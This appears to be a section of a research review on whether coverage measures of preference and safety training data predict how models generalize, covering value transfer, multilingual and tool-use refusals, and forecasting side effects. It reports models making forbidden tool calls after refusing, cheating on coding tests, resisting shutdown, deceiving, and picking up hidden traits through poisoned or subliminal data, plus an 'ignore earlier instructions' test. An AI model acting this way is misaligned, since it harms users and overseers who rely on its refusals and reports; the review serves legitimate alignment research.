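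*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) shows how hard such a lesson can be to detect. The researchers trained a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal, and it soon gave that refusal to harmful prompts it had never seen. When they replaced the refusal with a fixed, unrelated sentence, the model learned to give that sentence to new harmful prompts just as quickly, within about 100 training steps. Success on held-out harmful prompts therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to base its refusal on what the prompt asks for. Testing harmless prompts as well would reveal a model that refuses everything.

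### Survey questions with and without training data

Opinion surveys allow a cleaner comparison between covered and uncovered questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with Pew Research Center questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had no education beyond high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

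For each comparison, they trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings, and held out the other half. They varied the share of training examples that favored the first group's answer from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. For DPO, every pair contained both groups' answers, and only the labels changed.

They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All began with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. Some then went through DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt), or both in either order, for five training sequences in all.

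On questions the training data covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. Among answers that matched one group or the other, the share matching the more common group was about 12 percentage points higher than that group's share of the training examples. On uncovered questions, the answers shifted in the same direction but by less. They changed mainly as the mixture went from 30% to 70%, and making the data more one-sided than that had little further effect.

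The table gives the average distance from an even split between the two groups, in percentage points. A model that exactly reproduced each mixture would average 27.

| Groups compared | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Political party | 35.5 | 21.2 |
| Education | 34.0 | 10.6 |
| Religion | 36.3 | 20.3 |

The uncovered questions came from the same surveys and divided the same groups, so the gap in coverage was fairly small. But the lean was 40% to 69% weaker on them. The data also narrowed the range of answers less on these questions. Between 8% and 19% of answers matched neither group's majority, compared with less than 3% in most settings for covered questions.

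This experiment can't show that the prior accounts for the rest. Before training, all three base models chose the first option listed on at least 95% of the questions, regardless of its content. They had not learned the answer format, so their choices didn't reflect opinions that the trained models could have kept.

Asking models to reason before answering made their answers follow the training mixture more closely. The amount of exaggeration depended more on the type of training than on the choice of model or groups. Models exaggerated least when training ended with GRPO, and more when it ended with DPO or consisted only of supervised fine-tuning.

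Liu and colleagues found that opinions can pass from one model to another through training data that contains no opinion questions. They had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from standard tests, including one of grade-school math problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of their teachers' political, educational or religious leanings in every combination the researchers tried.

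### From one domain to others

OpenAI has tested whether good behavior spreads between much more distant situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used a language model to write conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 domains including law, education and health. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, and these criteria determined the reward.

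These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model did better than the comparison model on 44 of 53 evaluations, all of which other people or teams had built separately. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

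In a stricter test, the replaced 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, 14 of them significantly. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another model, trained on the traits without any health or science conversations, improved on health evaluations.

The conversations alone did not produce these gains. Seven of ten representative evaluations improved significantly with the original rewards, but none did when Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations and instead rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions.

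Some of the gain could have come from the model becoming more cautious. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But caution doesn't explain all of it, because the model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases that neither model had refused. It also improved on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, though the average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points.

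It's also debatable how far these evaluations are from the training data. The researchers point out that honesty about medical evidence and honesty about code may depend on one underlying tendency. If so, a list that counts them as separate behaviors would understate what the data covers. However, across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations had an average correlation of only 0.11. One common factor explained 28% of the variation, more than the 15–21% expected by chance, but the correlations are too weak for a developer to assume that improving one behavior will improve the rest.

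### Other languages and other harms

Refusals often carry over to languages missing from the data, but not always to the same extent. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that preference training in English alone reduced toxic text in 17 other languages. For one multilingual model, the chance of a toxic output fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, though the effect varied between languages.

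Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, varied the languages in the data. They took two Llama models whose weights other developers had edited to remove most refusals, and trained them with DPO to refuse 14 categories of harmful request. The table shows how often the models then gave harmful responses in six languages with less training text: Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

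| Languages in the preference data | Pairs | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English | 2,889 | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| English and five other major languages | 17,334 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 except English | 31,779 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful responses in both models. In the larger model, it still left a clear gap of up to 19.8%, in Slovenian. In the smaller model, it worked better than training on all 12 languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data is not enough, but their results support this only for the larger model.

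The two models had lost their refusals through different edits, so the difference may not be due to size. Both had also learned to refuse in several languages before those edits. The English pairs may have partly restored that earlier behavior. If so, English data would work less well on a model that had never learned to refuse.

A model may also recognize a harmful request in another language without refusing it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied 23 languages and found that models' internal activity usually showed whether a request was harmful, even in languages where the models rarely refused. Adding a signal taken from widely used languages brought the refusals back. That would explain why a small amount of data can sometimes close a large gap, since the model only has to learn to refuse requests it already recognizes as harmful.

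There is less direct evidence on leaving out whole categories of harm. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights identified from one category, tested the model on another, and concluded that different types of harm share a mechanism. This makes it plausible that the effects of refusal training would also spread between categories. But deleting weights differs from preference training, and the result doesn't show how many preference pairs a developer could safely leave out.

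### From chat to tools

A model's refusals in text may not carry over to other forms of response, such as tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave harmful requests to six models that could call software tools. All six sometimes refused in text while making the forbidden tool call in the same response. This happened 219 times even with system prompts that stressed safety.

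*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared chat refusals with tool use on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusals in chat poorly predicted its behavior with tools. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. The internal signal behind refusals was weaker during tool use in four of five models. Restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so the weaker signal can't be the only cause.

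Kutasov and colleagues found that misconduct in the agentic tests fell somewhat faster during training when they mixed in altered versions of reinforcement learning tasks built around harmful chat requests. The altered versions added tool definitions and more varied system prompts but kept the users' messages unchanged. The model was still talking to a human user and didn't need the tools for the task. Because the researchers changed the tools and system prompts together, it's unclear how much each contributed.

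Gaps in format can be more serious than gaps in topic. OpenAI's training on health conversations reduced cheating on code, whereas models that refuse a request in chat may carry out the same request with a tool. These experiments used different models and measures, so they don't establish which kind of gap is generally worse. Training also sometimes carries over between formats. Training on advice in chat improved Claude's behavior as an agent, and Google DeepMind found that similar data improved Gemini's behavior in agentic tests and long conversations.

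Google DeepMind also found that training on its advice data, which contained no tool calls, sometimes made the model worse at using tools. This makes this kind of improvement harder to measure. In one test, a model that can't use a tool may invent a reason for not using it, which looks like a refusal on principle. A developer should check that a model can still do the harmless version of a task before counting its inaction as good behavior.

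The system prompt used in training can also limit generalization. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trained models on four behaviors under various fixed system prompts. The further a prompt was from the model's default character, the less the behavior appeared without that prompt. Preference pairs collected with an unusual role in the system prompt may constrain behavior in ordinary conversations less than you would expect from their number.

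### What a coverage figure has to specify

The same data can have different, even opposite, effects on different starting models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code, a kind of training that can make models misbehave in unrelated conversations. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer. In *The Missing Half* (2026), training on refusals greatly reduced a different kind of risky behavior in two Qwen3 models but had almost no effect on a Llama model.

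When training data favors neither side, a model's behavior can depend on the training method. Liu and colleagues gave models a strong political leaning and then trained them further on data that favored both parties equally. Supervised fine-tuning brought the models close to an even split whatever their original leaning, but DPO left them close to where they started. Canceling a strong leaning with DPO required a clear majority of labels for the other party.

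Two models that give the same answers on an ordinary test can differ in how easily an instruction changes those answers. Liu and colleagues told Democratic-leaning models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer. Models that began neutral and acquired the leaning in a second stage of training switched on 39% of the relevant questions, compared with 14% for models that leaned Democratic after both stages.

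A coverage figure based only on preference pairs can't measure how much a dataset constrains a model, because it would be the same for every starting model and training method. To estimate constraint, a developer has to specify both, test the starting model in the situations the data lacks, and repeat the estimate when either changes. In a behavior list, the evidence on tools suggests listing each important behavior separately for chat and agentic use before dividing its topics more finely. Forecasts of generalization made before training have to account for the same factors.

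## Do coverage measures predict which untrained behaviors remain?

A developer who finds a gap in a dataset wants to know what the trained model will do there. To test whether a coverage measure predicts this, researchers have to calculate the measure before training, repeat the test on many datasets, and look at behaviors that the data doesn't contain. They also have to test the untrained model. Suppose a dataset lacks ten behaviors and the trained model gets four of them wrong. If the untrained model got the same four wrong, a developer could have predicted the failures without looking at the dataset.

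A coverage measure can be wrong in two ways. It can count a behavior as covered when the trained model still gets it wrong, or as uncovered when training changes it. Most research on prediction before training concerns the second kind of error.

### Training on one value at a time

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured how training on one value changes how well a model follows others. They used the 49 values from Claude's constitution that had enough preference pairs. They first taught four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to follow instructions, using 19,748 demonstrations that a language model had judged irrelevant to all 66 values on their list. For each value, they then trained a separate copy of each instruction-trained model with DPO on 4,000 preference pairs. They also trained a separate copy of each base model by supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic demonstrations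 of that value. This produced 392 models.

The 11,188 test scenarios set two values against each other. In one, a gardener demands a definite yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, so a clear answer competes with admitting uncertainty. A language model judged how well each reply followed a value, and the average over all scenarios involving that value is its alignment score, between 0 and 1. If the score for value *v₂* is *a* before training on value *v₁* and *a′* afterward, the generalization score is

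$$G(v_1,v_2)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a'-a}{1-a}&\text{if }a'\ge a,\\[2ex]\dfrac{a'-a}{a}&\text{if }a'<a.\end{cases}$$

For example, a model might be trained to give honest feedback on creative work and then tested on whether it resists group opinion. If training raises its alignment score on that test from 0.6 to 0.7, the model has closed a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, and *G* is 0.25. If training lowers the score to 0.45, the model has lost a quarter of its original alignment, and *G* is −0.25.

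Training on 49 values and testing on 66 gives a generalization matrix of 3,234 scores for each combination of base model and training method. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model after DPO, the score for the trained value averaged 0.33. Scores for the other values had an average absolute value of 0.18, and the lowest was −0.79. If we counted only the value each dataset was meant to teach, the others would appear uncovered, even though they changed on average more than half as much as the trained one.

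This somewhat overstates the error, because the other values were not entirely absent from the data. Each pair went into only one set, but the response that gives more honest feedback may also contain less padding, so a pair in the honesty set can still include a contrast in padding.

### Persona vectors and gradient directions

Liu and colleagues represented each value as a vector so that they could predict the matrix without training on the values. They assumed that training on one value strengthens another more when the two values' vectors are more similar.

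The simplest method embeds a short written description of each value. The more successful ones use the model's internal activations. The base model first answers a set of prompts in two ways, following the value in one response and opposing it in the other. A persona vector is the difference between the average activations for the two groups at one layer of the network:

$$p_v=\bar h(\text{follows }v)-\bar h(\text{opposes }v).$$

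The researchers chose the layer where adding the vector to the model's activations best steered its answers toward the value. A gradient direction is the average direction in which DPO would push the activations at that layer if the same responses were used as DPO pairs.

The prediction for two values is the cosine similarity of their persona vectors. For example, if each vector had only two entries, and the vectors were (2,0) for honest feedback and (1,1) for resisting group opinion, the similarity would be 0.71.

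Liu and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the similarities and the generalization scores. It was only 0.05 for embeddings of the descriptions and 0.45 for the best methods based on activations. Even a perfect similarity measure could reach only about 0.89, because it gives each pair of values a single score, while training on one value may affect the other more than the reverse.

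A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the joint distribution is roughly normal, a developer who uses the measure to guess which of two matrix entries is higher would be right about 65% of the time. The figure is about 52% for description embeddings and 86% at the ceiling.

Descriptions may do badly because training can link behaviors that are only loosely related in meaning. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Embedding examples of the behavior instead of a description worked much better, but not as well as using activations.

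Persona vectors calculated from the DPO training pairs predicted the matrix slightly better than those calculated from purpose-written responses, but the difference was within the margin of error. Gradient directions calculated from the training pairs predicted it worse. The purpose-written responses may differ more sharply in the relevant value than pairs from public datasets do.

A matrix measured on a different model is a much better predictor than any of these vectors. The DPO matrices of the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models had a rank correlation of 0.93. Changing the training method mattered more than changing the model, since the DPO and fine-tuning matrices for the smaller model correlated at only 0.65. Part of the agreement probably comes from the test, because all the models faced the same scenarios and some values may rise after almost any training. Still, a developer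 may learn more from training a small model on the data than from comparing vectors.

### Combining and grouping values

Developers usually train on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues also tested combinations. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, with 2,000 preference pairs per value. They chose sets that varied widely in coherence, which is the average similarity between the persona vectors of a set's values.

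They then tested how firmly each model held to its values. They inserted a reply that violated one of those values into the conversation, as if the model had written it, and had the user say "Tell me more". Models trained on more coherent sets returned to their values more often, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Coherence calculated from written descriptions did not significantly predict how often models returned to their values (0.12).

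One explanation is that similar values reinforce one another. A simpler one is that six similar values amount to one broad value with 12,000 pairs, so each behavior gets more data. Either way, a developer who chose values for coherence would tend to get a narrower list, so gaining robustness this way may reduce coverage.

The researchers also used persona vectors to sort values into categories, a procedure they call ValueMap. From the 266 values that *Values in the Wild* found in conversations with Claude, ValueMap produced four categories: attunement (emotional support and healthy relationships), rigor (careful reasoning and good work), stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties), and integrity (honesty and professional norms).

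ValueMap's categories were made without the generalization matrices, so the matrices could be used to test them. If the categories are useful, training on two values from the same category should have similar effects on the other values. On a measure of this similarity, ValueMap's categories scored 2.6 standard deviations above random groupings. The original categories of *Values in the Wild*, which come from text embeddings, scored only about one standard deviation above. A behavior taxonomy built from descriptions can therefore put values that change together in training into different categories.

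The categories are not stable enough to treat as natural kinds, though. When Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with a smaller Qwen model, the new categories agreed only moderately with the old ones (0.24 on an index where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Predicting from the contents of the pairs

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels started from the preference pairs themselves rather than from similarity between values, which doesn't show what a particular dataset contains. They studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers have published the data and a copy of the model from every training stage. Values related to safety became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO.

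To predict the changes during DPO, they subtracted the model's activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one. They then measured how far this difference points along each value's direction and averaged over the dataset:

$$\text{predicted change in }v=\frac1n\sum_i\big(h(y_{w,i})-h(y_{l,i})\big)\cdot u_v,$$

where *u_v* is the direction for value *v*. Reversing the labels reverses the sign, so this method takes account of which response people preferred. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

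That is well above the 0.45 for single-value training, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often, which shifts many safety values together. A method that detects only this trend can rank hundreds of values fairly well, and Sun and colleagues think their method probably does this.

Their longer account, *Where do LLM values come from*, compares activation differences with gradients and text embeddings on several models and calls the overall results "somewhat inconclusive". Activation differences worked best for DPO and text embeddings for supervised fine-tuning. For one dataset of buggy code, though, embeddings reflected only ordinary programming and missed the weakening of some safety values, while activations predicted the changes moderately well. For most datasets, a random 1% of the examples gave nearly the same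 predictions as the whole, so the relevant signal seems to be spread thinly across the data. Sampling therefore reduces the compute needed, though it would miss rare contrasts.

### Side effects that topics don't reveal

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow flaw, most famously insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that never mention it. A teacher model instructed to favor a particular animal can pass on the preference through lists of numbers, much as the political leanings described in the previous section passed through answers to math problems.

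A coverage measure based on topics would predict neither effect. Numbers written by a teacher that favors pandas cover the same topics as numbers written by one that doesn't, so the measure would put pandas at zero for both datasets. Yet only the first dataset changes how often the trained model names pandas as its favorite animal. For insecure code, the measure would show good coverage of programming but no coverage of the conversations where the misconduct appears.

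Preference data can have such effects too. Ye and colleagues describe an earlier method, logit-linear selection, that picks examples associated with a hidden trait from an ordinary preference dataset. The associations are too weak to notice in any single example, but they add up during training. The method has produced 21 preference datasets with side effects that include a liking for certain animals and an evil persona.

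In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hidden preferences by imitating the effect of training. They ran a dataset through the untrained model, averaged the last-token activations across examples, and added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The multiple, α, sets the strength of the imitation. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favorite animal, leader or place.

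| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The method got the direction right in three cases but greatly underestimated the rate for Reagan. With a larger Qwen model, it predicted 23% for pandas, but the actual rate was 63%. It predicted a rise for New York City, but the rate fell sharply. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also lowered that rate, to 0.8%, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning in general. A fair test therefore needs two controls, the untrained model and a model trained on neutral data.

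The researchers also picked the α that gave the best result instead of fixing it in advance. A developer could not do this without already knowing the outcome, so the figures in the table are closer to a demonstration that the data contains a signal than to forecasts.

A keyword search and a language model that read the data for hidden preferences both predicted no change. This was nearly guaranteed, because Wang and colleagues had already used keywords, people and language models to remove any example related to the target. The result shows that such checks can miss a real effect, but not how often they would miss one in normal data.

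The safety results were less clear. Training on insecure code raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.8% to 45.4%, but training on secure code raised it more, to 47.9%. Fine-tuning this model on either kind of code seems to make it somewhat less safe.

### How well can people and models forecast side effects?

Ye and colleagues built their collection of 6,575 datasets with side effects partly so that forecasting could be tested. Each dataset has about 150 prompts with responses, and training a small model on it makes the model show at least one of eight behaviors more often. The behaviors include resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving, and acting as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

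Of the datasets, 72% had the same effect on all five other models the researchers tried as on the model used in the search. Among the datasets that were hardest to predict, the figure was 53%.

In a study with 64 of these datasets, 21 machine learning researchers read examples and picked the behavior they expected from the list of eight. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets induce several behaviors and any of them counted as correct. The best frontier model was right 86% of the time.

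These scores overstate how well the forecasters could predict. Two thirds of the datasets in the study made the model resist shutdown more, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the researchers did. Much of the frontier model's score also came from this answer. Ye and colleagues originally planned to count only the behavior that the search had aimed for. By that stricter standard, the researchers were right 21% of the time and the frontier model 57%, compared with 12.5% for chance, so the data still contains clues that a good reader can use.

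*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to what a developer needs. A forecaster is given a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common. To count, the increase must also exceed the drift that harmless data causes in the same model. The benchmark has over 5,000 such questions, and the answers come from multiple-choice tests of the fine-tuned models. The final test used only the five most capable models and datasets the forecaster had not seen.

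The same family of frontier models that did well for Ye and colleagues did poorly on Chen and colleagues' test. Seventeen models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and models forecasting their own behavior reached only 0.45. But Ye and colleagues told forecasters that each dataset had a side effect and asked which one, whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether there would be one at all. The correct answer was no for 78% of the test questions.

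They got better results, an AUC of 0.80, by combining four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often this type of failure emerged in earlier training runs
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward this failure, as judged by a language model that searches the data
- how strongly it pushes toward whichever failure it favors most
- how often the model shows the failure before training

The regression relied mostly on the third number. This makes sense if emergent misalignment works by giving a model a generally bad character, since a dataset full of deceptive answers could then make the model worse in ways that have little to do with deception. A developer who checks only the data relevant to each behavior would miss these effects. But the second and third numbers overlap a lot, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

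The forecasts were moderately more accurate than simple guessing. Their average squared error was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for giving every question the same probability of 22%, the share of failures that emerged. The fourth number was a poor predictor by itself. The benchmark counts only increases, so a model that deceived users before training and still does afterward counts as having no new failure.

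Both collections consist of demonstrations, and researchers deliberately put effects or flaws into most of the datasets. Side effects also occur by accident. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic traced an increase in dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 to training data about business skills, and learned of it only after release.

### Covered behaviors that still fail

A test of the other kind of error would compare behaviors that have little data with those that have plenty. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) made such a comparison in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* while testing a new training method. They trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, which had been edited to remove their refusals, on a cleaned mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. A language model sorted the training prompts and those from three safety benchmarks into categories of harm. Categories that each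 made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the benchmark prompts.

| Share of harmful responses | Categories with little data | Categories with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 29.7% | 16.5% |
| DPO in stages, from easy pairs to hard ones | 7.5% | 4.4% |

With ordinary DPO, the models failed 1.8 times as often in the thinly covered categories as in the well-covered ones. The staged method, which also updates the reference model after each stage, cut failures by about three quarters in both groups, so the ratio stayed almost the same at 1.7. A simple count of prompts predicted which group would do worse, but the training method had a larger effect on the failure rate. Models trained with the staged method failed less often in thinly covered categories than models trained with ordinary DPO did in well-covered ones.

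The categories with little data might also be harder to learn. Before training, the models gave harmful responses to between 73% and 94% of the prompts on each benchmark, which leaves fairly little room for large initial differences. But a request for malware can look like an ordinary programming question, so refusing it may take more examples than refusing an openly violent request. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having less data, researchers would have to vary the amount of data for the same category.

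The well-covered categories still failed one time in six. Bad labels were probably not the main cause, since Kumar and colleagues had kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. Labels are a serious problem in the original datasets. They judged 82% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF to be unsafe; annotators had chosen the safer of two bad answers. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. Only about one pair in eight passed the filter, so a count of pairs about harmful requests would have greatly overstated how much a model could learn from them about refusing such requests.

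Sun and colleagues trained Olmo on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Their method predicted that the model would become safer, because the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones. Instead, the model became less safe, because the preferred responses were still much less safe than what it would have written without the training, and training made its responses more like them. This problem could not be detected from the pairs alone, since the two responses differed in safety and the labels favored the safer one.

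A model's strong existing tendency can also keep good data from changing its behavior. Liu, Xu and colleagues tried to rebalance politically leaning models. When the training included GRPO, no mixture of answers restored balance in some of them, not even one that was 100% for the other party. GRPO has little to compare when a model almost always gives the same answer, so the model learns little however many questions the data covers.

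The number of examples also seems to be a poor guide. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares the training set sizes of 1,449 methods that AI systems developed to fix alignment failures. For seven types of failure, size had almost no correlation with how well a method worked (between −0.12 and 0.11). The methods also differed in their objectives and filtering, so adding data to any one method might still help.

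### Which studies test coverage itself

Most of these studies examine properties related to coverage, such as similarity between values or hidden signals in the data. Only two compare the same models on behaviors with more data and behaviors with less.

| Study | What it tests | Are the tested behaviors absent from the data? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Bhatia and colleagues | Whether similar values change together | Not strictly, since a pair can involve several values |
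| Sun and colleagues | Whether the average contrast predicts changes in values | Mostly not |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether activations reveal hidden preferences | Yes, judged by topic |
| Ye and colleagues | Whether readers can recognize side effects | Mostly, judged by topic |
| Chen and colleagues | Whether a dataset will make a failure more common | Sometimes |
| Kumar and colleagues | Coverage, as the share of prompts in a category | No, they are rare |
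| Liu, Xu and colleagues | Coverage, as whether a question is in the data | Yes |

Coverage predicted the direction of the difference in both direct tests. Models failed more in categories with little data, and survey answers followed the training mixture less closely on questions it left out. But both tests measured coverage very simply, one by a category's share of the prompts and the other by whether a question was included. Pukdee and colleagues tested a measure closer to the information matrix, but their outcome was how accurately a reward model ranks responses, which is only indirect evidence of how a language model behaves.

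Much of the data needed for a better test already exists. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues had a language model label every preference pair for all 66 values. These labels could be used to count, for each of the 49 training sets, the pairs in which the preferred response also follows each of the other values. Comparing these counts with the generalization matrix would show how much of the change in supposedly untrained values comes from contrasts already in the data. The scores for values with counts near zero would show how much of the change coverage doesn't explain.
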